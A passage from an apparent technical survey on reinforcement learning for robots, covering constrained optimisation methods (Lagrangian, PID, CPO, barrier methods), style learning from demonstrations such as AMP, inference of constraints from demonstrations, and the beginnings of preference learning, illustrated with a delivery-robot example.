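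A weighted reward gives the agent 1 for each step in the middle, λ₁ for each step on the left and λ₂ for each step on the right. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to the middle whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the two sides. If the larger multiplier is above 1, the agent goes to the side with that multiplier and stays there. If both are 1, every policy is optimal. The right multipliers are therefore easy to find in this example, but they don't specify what the agent should do.

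A bonus for randomness, like the one Lu and colleagues add, would break the tie. With their bonus at α = 0.5 and λ = 1, the delivery robot averages five close passes and earns about 4.9. With a small enough step size, the multiplier would settle at 1 and training could stop there, though the robot would earn about 0.1 less.

### Adjusting the multiplier after training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead keep updating the multiplier while the agent is in use. They treat it as part of the state, so the policy takes both the situation and the current multiplier as inputs.

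During training, the algorithm samples many combinations of multiplier and state and learns the best behaviour for each. It doesn't update the multiplier at this stage, so any reinforcement learning algorithm will work. Once the agent is in use, the multiplier starts at zero. After every fixed number of steps, the agent compares what it has achieved with what the designer required and adjusts the multiplier by the usual rule.

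The delivery robot would learn to take route A when the multiplier is below 1 and stay at the dock when it is above 1. Once deployed, it would alternate between the two, as in the table, but the alternation would now be part of the solution. The multiplier works as a memory because, as long as it stays above zero, it equals its starting value of 0.2 plus 0.1 times the total number of close passes over budget so far. The floor at zero limits how much credit the robot can build up by staying under budget.

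Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average of the agent's actual experience meets every requirement with probability one. They also prove that its expected reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the furthest any single measurement can be from its requirement. For the delivery robot, η = 0.1 and B = 5, so its expected earnings are at least 5 − 1.25 = 3.75, and it actually earns 5. The proof assumes that some policy meets every requirement by some margin, and that the measurements between adjustments are unbiased.

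They also tested the method on an agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. In 100 runs of 200,000 steps each, every run met all four requirements.

Running an ordinary Lagrangian algorithm continuously would also give the right averages, but the policy has to be relearned after each switch. In the three-location example, the multiplier for one side passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds of experience, but the policy didn't change until about 390,000. The designer could instead save every policy from training and pick one at random for each use, but this is impractical with large networks. Averaging the networks' parameters wouldn't work either, because the averaged network doesn't behave like a mixture of the originals.

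State augmentation requires the agent to measure its costs while it works. A delivery robot, for example, would have to keep counting close passes after leaving the laboratory. If only one policy is optimal at the final multiplier, the ordinary method can converge to it, and state augmentation is unnecessary.

### Frequencies and physical quantities

A budget is easier to choose than a weight only if the designer knows what the number means. Roy and colleagues mention an earlier project whose researchers first had to train an agent without limits to find out what cost values were typical. Roy's team avoids this step by using indicator costs, which are 1 when a particular behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The average of such a cost over all steps is the fraction of steps on which the behaviour occurs, so the budget is a frequency between 0 and 1.

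For a video-game character, "stay off lava" becomes a cost of 1 for every step on lava, with a budget of 0.01, which allows lava on at most 1% of steps. To require a behaviour, the designer assigns the cost to steps without it. If the character has to look at the marker at least 90% of the time, every step when it looks elsewhere has a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.1. This avoids using a bonus on every step, which may lead the agent to delay finishing the task, or a penalty on every step, which may lead it to try to end the episode early.

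Discounting rescales the budget without changing its meaning. If an episode continues indefinitely with γ = 0.99, the discount factors add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so a frequency of 1% corresponds to a discounted cost of 1. Roy and colleagues instead average the cost over each batch of experience, which also weights early and late steps equally.

The designer still has to decide what to count. If the delivery robot's indicator is 1 on every step within half a metre of a person, a slow encounter may count thirty times and a quick one twice. The budget then limits the time the robot spends near people rather than the number of people it passes.

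Average costs suit quantities that matter by degree. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) uses both indicator costs and average costs for walking robots. The indicators cover events that should hardly ever happen, such as a joint exceeding its range or the robot's body touching the ground. Some of the ranges come from the file that describes the robot's hardware. An average cost limits the speed at which the feet slide on the ground, because some sliding is unavoidable on a slippery surface. The budget for sliding is in metres per second, and an energy budget could be in joules.

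A budget of exactly zero is rarely workable, because policies choose actions partly at random during training and even a good one will occasionally break the rule. Kim and colleagues therefore use a small positive budget.

### Limits and "as little as possible"

A budget does not influence a policy that stays below it. Suppose the designer allows the delivery robot twelve close passes. Route A has only ten, so after one shift the multiplier falls from 0.2 to 0, and from then on the robot's reward is its earnings alone. If a second route had the same earnings and only seven close passes, the robot would have no reason to prefer it.

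This behaviour suits a true limit, such as a motor's maximum torque, since nobody benefits if the robot stays far below it, but not features the designer wants to minimise. A designer who sets a generous energy budget and hopes the robot will use less will probably be disappointed, because using more energy to raise the return carries no penalty within the budget.

An impossible budget causes the opposite problem. If the delivery robot can't stay at the dock, every policy has at least five close passes per shift. With a budget of three, the robot soon settles on route B, but the multiplier keeps rising by 0.2 per shift. Roy and colleagues created a similar situation by requiring a character never to touch the ground. The multiplier grew until the network's estimates diverged and performance collapsed. The agent didn't recover when they replaced the requirement with a feasible one.

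They fix this by rescaling the multipliers so that the multipliers and the weight on the main reward always add up to 1. If a limit is impossible to meet, training may still neglect the task, but the size of the policy updates stays bounded. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) does something similar by dividing the whole objective by 1 + λ.

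### Setting a standard for the task and minimising the cost

If the designer knows how well the robot has to do its job, they can make that the constraint and minimize the cost instead. For example, the designer could require average earnings of at least 4 and minimize the number of close passes. The robot would then take route A on 40% of shifts and stay at the dock on the rest, averaging four close passes per shift.

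Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, applied this idea to robots. They wanted to prevent bang-bang control, in which a policy switches rapidly between the largest possible forces in opposite directions. Such a policy may score well in simulation, but it wastes energy and wears out the machine. Their problem is

minimise E[Q_c(s, a)] subject to E[Q_r(s, a)] ≥ V̄

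where Q_c and Q_r are the expected future cost and reward, and V̄ is the required standard. The multiplier now applies to the reward. It rises while the robot does its task too badly and falls once the robot exceeds the standard, which leaves more room to reduce the cost.

Bohez and colleagues ran their main test on a simulation of the Minitaur, a four-legged robot, on rough ground. The robot had to reach a target speed while using as little motor power as possible, with an extra penalty if its legs hit its body. They compared this with rewarding speed minus α times the cost, for several fixed values of α. To make the comparison fairer, they stopped rewarding speed above the target. The table shows the results for α = 0.001, averaged over four training runs.

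| Target speed (m/s) | Fixed weight: speed above target | Fixed weight: cost (W) | Constraint: speed above target | Constraint: cost (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.01 | 104 | 0.01 | 127 |
| 0.2 | −0.01 | 210 | 0.03 | 107 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 155 | 0.04 | 90 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 196 | 0.05 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 251 | 0.05 | 143 |

At 0.5 m/s, the constrained robot used 43% less power than the fixed-weight robot and stayed closer to the target speed. With α three times larger, the robot stood still at every target speed. With smaller values of α, it generally went too fast and used more power.

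At 0.1 m/s, the policy trained with a fixed weight used less power than the constrained policy, though its robot was slightly too slow. Constrained training also didn't find the minimum power for that speed requirement. The constrained policy trained for 0.3 m/s easily meets the 0.1 m/s requirement and used only 90 watts, while the one trained for 0.1 m/s used 127.

A required standard also stops influencing the agent once the agent exceeds it. In another test, a simulated humanoid had to achieve an average reward of at least 0.9 out of 1 while using as little force as possible. When it only had to stand, its control penalty was 80% lower than with training on the benchmark's original reward, and its average reward was still 0.96. When it had to walk, it could use less force by slowing down, and its average reward was 0.87, compared with 0.96 when trained on the original reward. In the second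 half of each episode, after it had got up and started moving, its average reward was 0.90, almost exactly the required standard.

A robot can also meet a target for average speed by alternating between running and standing. Bohez and colleagues address this with a separate multiplier for every state, which a neural network learns along with the estimates of reward and cost. The requirement then applies to the expected future reward from each state the robot visits. In training, a single multiplier made the Minitaur alternate between going too fast and too slowly, while the separate multipliers kept it near its target speed. The robot can still slow down briefly, because the requirement applies to expected future reward and not to the speed at each instant.

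They also combined a frequency requirement with a main objective on a real robot arm. The arm had to move a cube to a target while keeping it visible to a camera 95% of the time, despite obstacles in between. For the first 200 training steps, learning concentrated on visibility. Later the weights settled at about 80% for reaching the target and 20% for visibility, and the arm learned to turn its wrist so that the cube faced the camera.

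### Lagrangian solvers

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) introduced RCPO, a Lagrangian method that learns at three speeds. The critic, a network that predicts the future penalised reward r − λc, learns fastest. The policy learns more slowly, and the multiplier λ changes slowest, so the policy can adapt to each change in the penalty. RCPO adjusts λ using the cost the designer wants to limit, such as average torque, even though the critic learns from a discounted version of that cost.

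Tessler and colleagues set a 25% limit on average torque for six simulated robots. With their method, RCPO, torque ended between 15.2% and 26.7%, slightly over the limit on three of them. A fixed penalty weight of 0.1 worked about as well as RCPO on a four-legged robot, but on a two-legged one it led to a reward of −0.4, against 1,547 for RCPO. RCPO did badly on one of the walking robots, where it ended with 25.2% torque and a reward of only 592. Without any penalty, that robot was already within the limit at 24.6% and earned 3,364.

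Moving the multiplier slowly has a drawback. It keeps rising as long as the cost is over budget, even if the cost is already dropping fast. By the time the cost reaches the budget, the multiplier is too high, so the cost drops too far and the cycle starts again. Stooke and colleagues recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering, where a controller that responds only to the accumulated error (integral control) tends to overshoot. They replaced it with a PID controller, which adds two terms:

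λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × recent increase in cost)

The proportional term, with strength K_P, responds to the current excess, so it shrinks as soon as the cost starts to fall. The derivative term, with strength K_D, responds to increases in cost, even under budget, but not to decreases, so it never discourages the policy from reducing its cost. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the usual update.

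In simulations of robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation. A faster integral term could also remove it, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. In one of the harder tasks, adding the derivative term prevented the cost from overshooting the budget at all.

PID control reduces oscillation caused by delay, but it wouldn't stop the delivery robot from switching, because at every multiplier except exactly 1, either route A or the dock is best.

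### Trust regions and barriers

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm Achiam and colleagues introduced, checks the budget before each change to the policy. It uses experience from the current policy π_k to estimate how a nearby policy π would do, and solves

maximise the expected reward advantage of π
subject to J_C(π_k) + (expected cost advantage of π) / (1 − γ) ≤ d
and average KL divergence between π and π_k ≤ δ

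The advantage of an action is how much more reward or cost it leads to than the current policy's average in the same state. The last condition defines the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the estimates to be useful. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the estimates have the right value and slope at the current policy but become less accurate further away. A step that the estimates show to be within budget can therefore still exceed it slightly, and Achiam and colleagues give an upper bound on the excess.

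The delivery robot makes only one decision per shift, so these estimates are exact. Starting from a policy that mostly stays at the dock, CPO would raise the probability of route A in small steps until it reached the coin toss and then, in principle, stay there. It wouldn't cycle, because it uses the budget to limit the next policy instead of searching for a penalty that produces the right one.

This precision makes CPO harder to implement, because it requires second derivatives and a search for an acceptable step size. Stooke and colleagues cite a comparison on simulated robots in which simpler Lagrangian algorithms did as well or better. Bohez and colleagues say that methods like CPO assume the initial policy already satisfies the constraints. This assumption is realistic for a limit on torque, which a motionless robot satisfies, but not for a required speed that the robot hasn't yet learned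 to reach.

Interior-point Policy Optimization, which Liu, Ding and Liu (2019) introduced in *IPO*, adds a barrier to the objective instead:

maximise J(π) + log(d − J_C(π)) / t

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget, so training strongly favors policies that stay under the budget. The designer chooses t, which controls how sharp the barrier is. With a large t, the barrier has almost no effect until the cost is very close to the budget.

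Suppose the delivery robot's policy takes route A on a fraction p of shifts and stays at the dock on the rest. The objective is 10p + log(5 − 10p)/t, which is largest when the average number of close passes is 5 − 1/t. With t = 20, the robot averages 4.95 close passes and earns 4.95. This mixture is the only best policy because the barrier is curved.

The robot gives up 0.05 in earnings, which is 1/t. Liu and colleagues prove that with m limits the loss is at most m/t, provided the best policy is strictly within the budget. They found that raising t reduces the loss but slows learning. *CSPO* (2026) notes that a higher t also makes the objective steeper near the boundary. Stooke and colleagues object that noisy cost estimates could put the policy on the wrong side of the barrier.

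The barrier also weakly influences policies that are well within the budget, because its slope, 1/(t × unused budget), acts as a multiplier that is never zero. In tests by Liu and colleagues, CPO learned faster than their own method but stopped improving once it met the limit, while theirs went on to find policies with higher reward and lower cost. They also had to search for a good initial multiplier and learning rate for the Lagrangian method they tested, and poor choices led to low rewards.

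The barrier can't start from a policy that is over budget, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. Kim and colleagues, who limit more than ten quantities at once, solve this by loosening the budget temporarily:

current limit = max(d, J_C(π) + α × d)

Suppose the delivery robot starts on route A with ten close passes, a budget of five, t = 20 and α = 0.002. Its first limit is 10.01, which leaves an unused budget of 0.01. The slope of the barrier is then 1/(20 × 0.01) = 5 per close pass, while each close pass on route A earns 1. The policy therefore moves away from the limit until it averages 9.96 close passes, and the next limit is 9.97. These steps repeat until the limit reaches five. This works only if the margin α is small enough. With α = 0.02, the slope would be 0.5, less than the earnings per close pass, and the robot would stay on route A.

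## How do demonstrations teach style alongside a task?

A designer can only set a weight or a budget for a quality that can be measured. For qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as a natural gait, it is often easier to show the agent an example. A demonstration is a recording of behaviour the designer likes, such as a person steering the delivery robot, a dog trotting or another robot at work. Because the agent also has a task to do, the designer has to decide how closely it should follow the recording.

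### Copying actions, following a clip and matching a distribution

Behavioural cloning is the most direct method. Suppose a person steers the delivery robot for a week while the robot logs each state s and each steering command a. A network then learns to predict the person's command from the state by minimising

−E[ log π(a|s) ]

over the logged pairs. This requires no reward and no trial and error, but it copies the task and the manner together. The robot learns to go where the person went, and the designer can't ask for a different errand in the same style. The method also needs the demonstrator's actions, and motion capture, which records the positions of a moving body, doesn't contain them. A recording of a dog shows where its legs went but not what a robot's motors should do. Small mistakes can also take the robot into situations that the person never met, where it has nothing to copy.

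Tracking a reference motion avoids the need for actions. The agent receives a reward at each moment for being close to the pose in the recording, for example

r_t = exp(−k‖x_t − x̂_t‖²)

where x_t is its own pose, x̂_t is the recorded pose at the same moment and k sets how strict the comparison is. It finds suitable actions by trial and error. Vollenweider, Bjelonic and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills through Multiple Adversarial Motion Priors in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that someone has to choose the right clip for each situation and keep the agent synchronised with it, which gets harder as the collection of clips grows. Tracking also leaves little room for a task. If the only clip shows a dog walking straight ahead, a robot that has to turn left loses reward for turning.

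The third approach is to match the distribution of the recorded behaviour. The agent's movements should be of the kinds that occur in the recordings, in similar proportions, but it doesn't have to reproduce any clip from start to finish. A separate reward sets the task. Peng and colleagues developed this approach for animated characters in *AMP* (Adversarial Motion Priors, 2021).

### The discriminator and the style reward

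AMP trains two networks together. One is the policy. The other is the discriminator, which tries to tell recorded movement from the policy's movement. It looks at transitions, each consisting of a state s and the state s′ that follows it. Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy acts in simulation, and the algorithm stores its transitions.
2. The discriminator D practises on a mixture of these transitions and recorded ones. Its target is +1 for a recorded transition and −1 for one from the policy.
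3. The algorithm converts the discriminator's output for each of the policy's transitions into a style reward.
4. It adds the task reward and improves the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

In step 2, the discriminator minimises

E_data[(D(s, s′) − 1)²] + E_policy[(D(s, s′) + 1)²] + (w_gp/2) E_data[‖∇D(s, s′)‖²]

The first two terms measure how far its outputs are from their targets. The third, the gradient penalty, discourages the output from changing steeply around the recorded movements, which makes training more stable.

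The style reward in step 3 is

r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25 (D(s, s′) − 1)²)

which always lies between 0 and 1. To see what it measures, ignore the gradient penalty and suppose that a transition has probability p in the recordings and q under the policy. The output that minimises the loss is then D = (p − q)/(p + q), and the style reward becomes 1 − (q/(p + q))².

| How common the transition is | D | Style reward |
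|---|---|---|
| Almost only in the recordings | 1 | 1 |
| Three times as common in the recordings | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Equally common in both | 0 | 0.75 |
| Three times as common under the policy | −0.5 | 0.44 |
| Only under the policy | −1 | 0 |

A policy that matched the recordings perfectly would therefore receive 0.75 at every step. The table also shows that a policy can lose reward for making one of the dog's own movements too often. A robot that always trots will score worse for trotting than one that trots about as often as the dog did.

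In step 4, the total reward is the familiar weighted sum:

r = w_task × r_task + w_style × r_style

### Training a robot on 4.5 seconds of dog movement

In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested whether the method would work on a real four-legged robot, the A1, which can break, unlike an animated character. They used 4.5 seconds of recordings of a German Shepherd, made up of short clips of the dog pacing, trotting, cantering and turning in place. They converted the dog's movements into joint angles for the robot's differently proportioned body.

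The task was to match commanded forward, sideways and turning speeds. The weights were 0.65 for style and 0.35 for the task. In simulation, 5,280 robots trained in parallel for 16 hours on one graphics processor, gathering about 4.2 years of experience. The simulation varied the robot's mass, the ground's friction and the motors' strength so that the policy would work on a real robot and real ground.

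Escontrela and colleagues compared this with two other rewards. One contained only the task. The other added 13 hand-made style terms from earlier work, including penalties for high torque, sudden changes of action and collisions, with scales ranging from 10 down to 0.00000025. The measure of efficiency was the cost of transport:

cost of transport = mechanical power / (weight × speed)

At a cost of transport of 1, the robot's motors do as much work as it would take to lift the robot by the distance it travels. The results below come from simulation.

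| Commanded speed (m/s) | Dog data: speed | Dog data: cost | Hand-made style: speed | Hand-made style: cost | No style: speed | No style: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 1.07 | 0.41 | 1.54 | 0.42 | 14.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.37 | 0.82 | 8.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.28 | 1.40 | 1.22 | 6.05 |
| 1.6 | 1.52 | 1.12 | 1.67 | 1.41 | 1.61 | 5.18 |

The robot without a style reward followed the commands well, but moved by vibrating its legs violently against the ground. This exploited inaccuracies in the simulator, and the team judged it too dangerous to try on the real machine. Its cost of transport ranged from 5.18 to 14.03, compared with 0.93 to 1.12 for the robot trained on the dog data. The hand-made reward terms also removed the vibration and gave a cost of transport of 1.37 to 1.54. Training on the dog data lowered this by a further 21% to 32%.

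The dog-trained robot was 4% to 10% slower than commanded at every speed, which suggests that it gave up some accuracy for style. The slower speed doesn't explain its efficiency, because the cost of transport is measured per unit of distance. The robot with hand-made terms ran too fast instead, by up to 10%.

Escontrela and colleagues attribute the savings to evolution, which has made dogs efficient walkers. The real robot also changed gait as a dog does, from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 m/s. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by training on an animal or a machine that moves inefficiently. The comparison also used only one hand-made reward, and its designers could have penalised torque more heavily. The experiment does show that a few seconds of data can replace 13 reward terms that somebody would otherwise have to write and adjust.

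### The weight between task and style

The 13 scales are gone, but the designer still has to choose the weight between task and style. With weights of 0.35 on task and 0.65 on style, the robot should accept a loss of 0.1 in style reward only if the task reward rises by at least 0.19. The designer has no more reason to trust that exchange rate than the delivery robot's two close passes per unit of earnings. It is arguably harder to interpret, because the meaning of a close pass is fixed, whereas the discriminator that scores style changes during training. The same stride can score 0.9 early on, when the policy rarely produces it, and 0.75 once the policy has learned to move like the dog.

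Vollenweider and colleagues add the style reward to the task reward without explicit weights, but they still set the balance between the two implicitly. Their task rewards have their own weights, such as 1.5 for matching the commanded speed, and doubling all of these would halve the relative importance of style. Their style reward also uses a different formula, log(1 + e^D), which has no upper limit.

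A designer could in principle replace the weight with a requirement, as Bohez and colleagues did for motor power. The robot would have to stay within, say, 0.05 m/s of the commanded speed and otherwise move as much like the dog as possible. A Lagrange multiplier would then set the trade-off between matching the speed and imitating the dog.

### Which features are the style?

A recording doesn't indicate which parts of it matter. Suppose the designer records an experienced courier as a model for the delivery robot. The courier slows down near prams, keeps to the right, walks at 1.4 m/s and stops at the same bakery every morning. The designer wants the robot to slow down near prams and probably to keep to the right, but not to stop at the bakery.

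In AMP, the designer settles this by choosing the discriminator's inputs. Anything left out of them can't affect the style reward. Vollenweider and colleagues give it 50 numbers per state, including the body's height, its speed and the positions of the joints. In *HumanMimic*, Tang, Hiraoka and colleagues (2023) use 78 for a simulated humanoid and describe them as carefully selected by hand. Learning from demonstrations therefore moves some of the specification work from writing reward terms to choosing features.

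Speed is a feature in both of these projects and in the states that Escontrela and colleagues extracted from the dog, so it counts as part of the style. The style therefore conflicts with the task when the task requires a speed that the recordings lack. Their robot handled speeds that the dog never ran at, though the conflict may have contributed to its running slightly slow. A policy can depart only so far from its examples. In *AMP*, characters trained only on walking examples failed to keep up when the task required high speeds.

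The choice of features also affects how well the robot does its job. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, point out that most motion priors compare only the geometry of movement, such as joint angles. They gave the discriminator physical quantities instead, including the motion of the centre of mass, the robot's momentum and the forces at its feet. Their reference movements came from an optimisation program, not from people. Compared with AMP, their humanoid kept an 80% recovery rate under pushes 16.7% stronger, recovered 47.9% faster and had a 35.4% smaller speed error. These results suggest that a robot can match the geometry of a demonstration without copying what keeps the demonstrator balanced.

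The method matches a distribution, so designers also have to choose the proportions of each motion in the data. Tang and colleagues had about 43 seconds of standing, squat walking, normal walking and running. They set how often each was sampled in training, from 15% for standing to 35% for normal walking. None of the clips showed a transition between gaits, but the simulated robot changed smoothly from standing to running as the commanded speed rose to 5 m/s.

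### Several styles, and skills with no recording

If two recordings show different ways of doing the same task, the designer may want to choose which one the policy uses. Vollenweider and colleagues found that ordinary AMP doesn't allow this. The policy may adopt whichever style is easier, or blend the two. A single discriminator classifies both styles as real movement, so it doesn't penalize the policy for using the wrong one.

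Multi-AMP trains a separate discriminator for each style. The policy receives an extra input called a selector, a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the style in use. Only that style's discriminator supplies the style reward. An operator can then change the style by changing the selector.

The method was tested on a four-legged robot with wheels on its feet. The robot had to walk on all fours, duck under a table, and stand up on its hind legs and drive around on two wheels. The walking data came from another learned policy and the ducking data from an optimisation program, so demonstrations don't have to come from people or animals. There was no recording of standing up, so that skill used hand-written task rewards and a style reward of zero, but it remained an option in the selector. The policy that learned all three skills took about 300 more rounds of training than one that learned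 only to stand, but ended up performing equally well.

Sitting down again was harder. The hand-written rewards worked in simulation, but on the real robot the front legs hit the ground so hard that the load on the knees exceeded a safety limit. The team had no recording of a gentle descent, so they recorded the robot standing up and played the recording backwards. The front feet are at rest on the ground when the original movement starts, so they land with no speed in the reversed version. After training on the reversed recording, the robot bent its hind legs and lowered its body before tipping forward.

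Vollenweider and colleagues also had to switch off the task reward briefly after each command to sit. Rewarding a level body during the descent made the robot hurry, which spoiled the style. Giving task and style separate periods removes the need for a weight to balance them, but it is only possible when a task has a phase in which the result can wait. They conclude that their method saves time on rewards but requires more time to produce recordings, which don't exist for most specialised tasks.

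### Motion priors on humanoid robots in 2026

Motion priors have since become a standard tool for humanoid robots, though designers don't use them for everything. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a real humanoid that learned to walk, goose-step, run, jump and climb stairs. AMP made learning faster and more accurate for the walking-type gaits. It restricted how far the robot moved its limbs when running and jumping, so the researchers left it out for those two gaits. They kept a reward for all five gaits that was based on tracking joint angles that rise and fall in a regular wave.

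Some systems that learn style from demonstrations still use hand-made reward terms. Tang and colleagues penalised jerky actions, high torque and rapid acceleration. *DAMP* (2026), another system for humanoids, adds a task reward and a style reward, each with its own coefficient, though it adjusts the balance dynamically.

Training can also be unstable. According to Tang and colleagues, discriminators with the usual losses often suffer from mode collapse, in which the policy reproduces only a few of the recorded movements. Their alternative loss measures the distance between the distributions of the policy's movements and the recorded ones, even when the two don't overlap. But when its scores were unbounded, those for the policy's early attempts quickly became so negative that the style reward was almost zero and the robot had nothing to learn from, so they compressed the scores inside the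 loss.

*HuMBLE* (2026) objects more broadly that a learned style reward influences behaviour only indirectly, which makes fine control difficult. For example, an operator who wants the robot to lift its knees slightly higher has no knee-height parameter to adjust. In *HuMBLE*, the training algorithm had access to full-body reference movements, but the finished policy runs without them. The Atlas R1 humanoid followed changing steering commands in the style of the human data, and a Unitree G1 went from walking to sprinting.

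### Learning limits from what demonstrators avoid

Demonstrations can also reveal a constraint. If a courier regularly takes a longer route when a shorter one is available, something is probably wrong with the shorter one. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two bridges, the quicker of which has a lion on it. The lion is missing from the simulator, so an agent trained there would choose the quicker bridge. An agent that had watched an expert take the slower bridge could learn to avoid the quicker one without knowing about the lion.

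*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turns this idea into an algorithm. The method requires a model of how the system moves and a description of what the demonstrator was trying to minimise. It generates paths that do better by that measure than the demonstrated ones, infers that these paths must be unsafe, and looks for a forbidden region that rules them out but allows the demonstrated paths.

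Many forbidden regions could explain the same paths. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them by probability. They assume that demonstrators are good at the task but not perfect, and take each permitted path ξ with probability

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

where R(ξ) is the known reward for the path and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted paths. Banning a path removes it from Z and makes every remaining path more likely. The best single constraint is therefore the one that rules out the most probability without ruling out anything a demonstrator did.

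For example, suppose the courier can use three corridors that take one, two and three minutes, and loses one point of reward per minute. With no constraint, the courier chooses them with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the courier makes ten trips and always takes the two-minute corridor, assuming a ban on the one-minute corridor makes those trips about 57,000 times as likely. Assuming a ban on the three-minute corridor as well makes them another 23 times as likely, even though the courier may have had no reason to use it.

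Scobee and Sastry recognise that maximising likelihood alone favours banning everything that nobody was seen to do. Their algorithm adds one constraint at a time and stops when the next one would bring the predicted paths only slightly closer to the observed ones. They prove that the constraints chosen this way rule out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size. With their stopping threshold of 0.1, the algorithm would still ban the three-minute corridor after these ten trips. A hundred trips would help, because an unconstrained courier would probably have used the corridor on some of them.

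In their main experiment, 16 volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into squares one foot wide and learned the reward from earlier walks without the obstacle. The algorithm found the obstacle, but marked only some of the squares it covered and also marked three empty ones. With a lower threshold, it would have found more of the obstacle but might have produced more false alarms.

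The method has two other limitations. It can't detect a ban on something that people wouldn't do anyway. In a simulated grid with 100 demonstrations, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right. It also misses any constraint that the demonstrations violate even once. If the courier takes the one-minute corridor once in a hundred trips, the algorithm can no longer infer a ban on it. It therefore can't learn a budget of five close passes, which permits the behaviour in moderation.

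Anwar and colleagues extended the approach to continuous movement, where nobody can list every state. A network ζ(s, a) estimates whether each action is allowed, and training alternates between two steps. The first trains the policy to maximise the known reward while avoiding actions that ζ currently marks as disallowed, using the Lagrangian method of Tessler and colleagues. The second raises ζ's estimate for the expert's actions and lowers it for the policy's. A further term favours small sets of constraints. As in AMP, a classifier compares the agent with the demonstrator, but its output is a cost with a budget near zero instead of a reward.

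### What the learned constraint represents

Anwar and colleagues report that their learned constraints also work for agents with different bodies and different rewards. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) gives a reason for caution. An expert avoids hitting a tree and also avoids every state from which hitting it is inevitable, and the algorithm may learn this larger set of states as the constraint. For a delivery robot, the set would include being two metres from a pedestrian while moving so fast that it needs three metres to stop. A robot with better brakes that used the same constraint would be needlessly cautious, and one with worse brakes could obey it and still hit someone.

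Demonstrations of several tasks make it easier to separate constraints from goals. If a courier avoids the same corridor on every errand, the errands themselves are probably not the reason. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) gives conditions under which a constraint learned this way will keep an agent safe on new tasks, but it does not address the errors that come from having few demonstrations.

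The methods so far need to know the demonstrator's reward. Lindner and colleagues removed this requirement in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023), though the demonstrators must still be safe. According to *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023), their method averages chosen features over each demonstrator's behaviour and treats every mixture of those averages as safe. This is sound if the hidden limits apply to weighted sums of these features. Suppose one courier averages two close passes and eight minutes on the cycle path per shift, and another averages six close passes and two minutes. A robot that averages four close passes and five minutes is halfway between them, so it meets any such limit that both couriers meet.

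Unlike a strict ban, this approach can represent limits on averages, but it can't certify anything outside the mixtures. With only these two couriers, it wouldn't certify a robot that made one close pass and spent one minute on the cycle path, although most people would prefer that robot to either courier.

Demonstrators may also differ in their preferences while respecting the same limits. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) groups demonstrations by apparent preference and learns a set of reward weights for each group, but one set of constraints for everyone. Applied to couriers, it might learn that some hurry and others save energy, but all stay out of the playground.

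## How do human comparisons teach style?

People can use comparisons to teach an agent a behaviour they can't perform themselves, as long as they can recognise it. In preference learning, a person watches two short clips of the agent and chooses the better one, and the algorithm estimates a reward from many such choices. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed the version that much later work follows in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They had in mind robots with many joints and bodies very unlike ours, which people would struggle to control well enough to give a good demonstration.

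### From two clips to a policy

The judge watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and can pick one, call them equally good or say that they can't be compared. The algorithm discards pairs that the judge can't compare. A neural network called the preference model assigns a reward to every step, and training adjusts these rewards so that the clips' totals predict the judge's answers.

The link between totals and answers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two clips, then

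P(judge prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

Only the difference between the totals matters. A difference of 0 means a 50% chance, 1 means about 73%, 2 means 88% and 3 means 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Training minimises −log P, where P is the probability that the preference model gave to the judge's choice. If the judge picks clip 1 and the model scored both clips equally, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 if the model scored clip 1 higher by 1, and rises to 1.31 if it scored clip 1 lower by 1. If judges pick clip 1 in 73 out of 100 comparisons, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is almost exactly 1. The gap therefore measures how consistently people choose a clip, which may differ from how much better they think it is. For example,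 a tiny improvement that everybody notices gets a large gap. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that judges answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the effect of a careless answer.

Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves it using the preference model's rewards.
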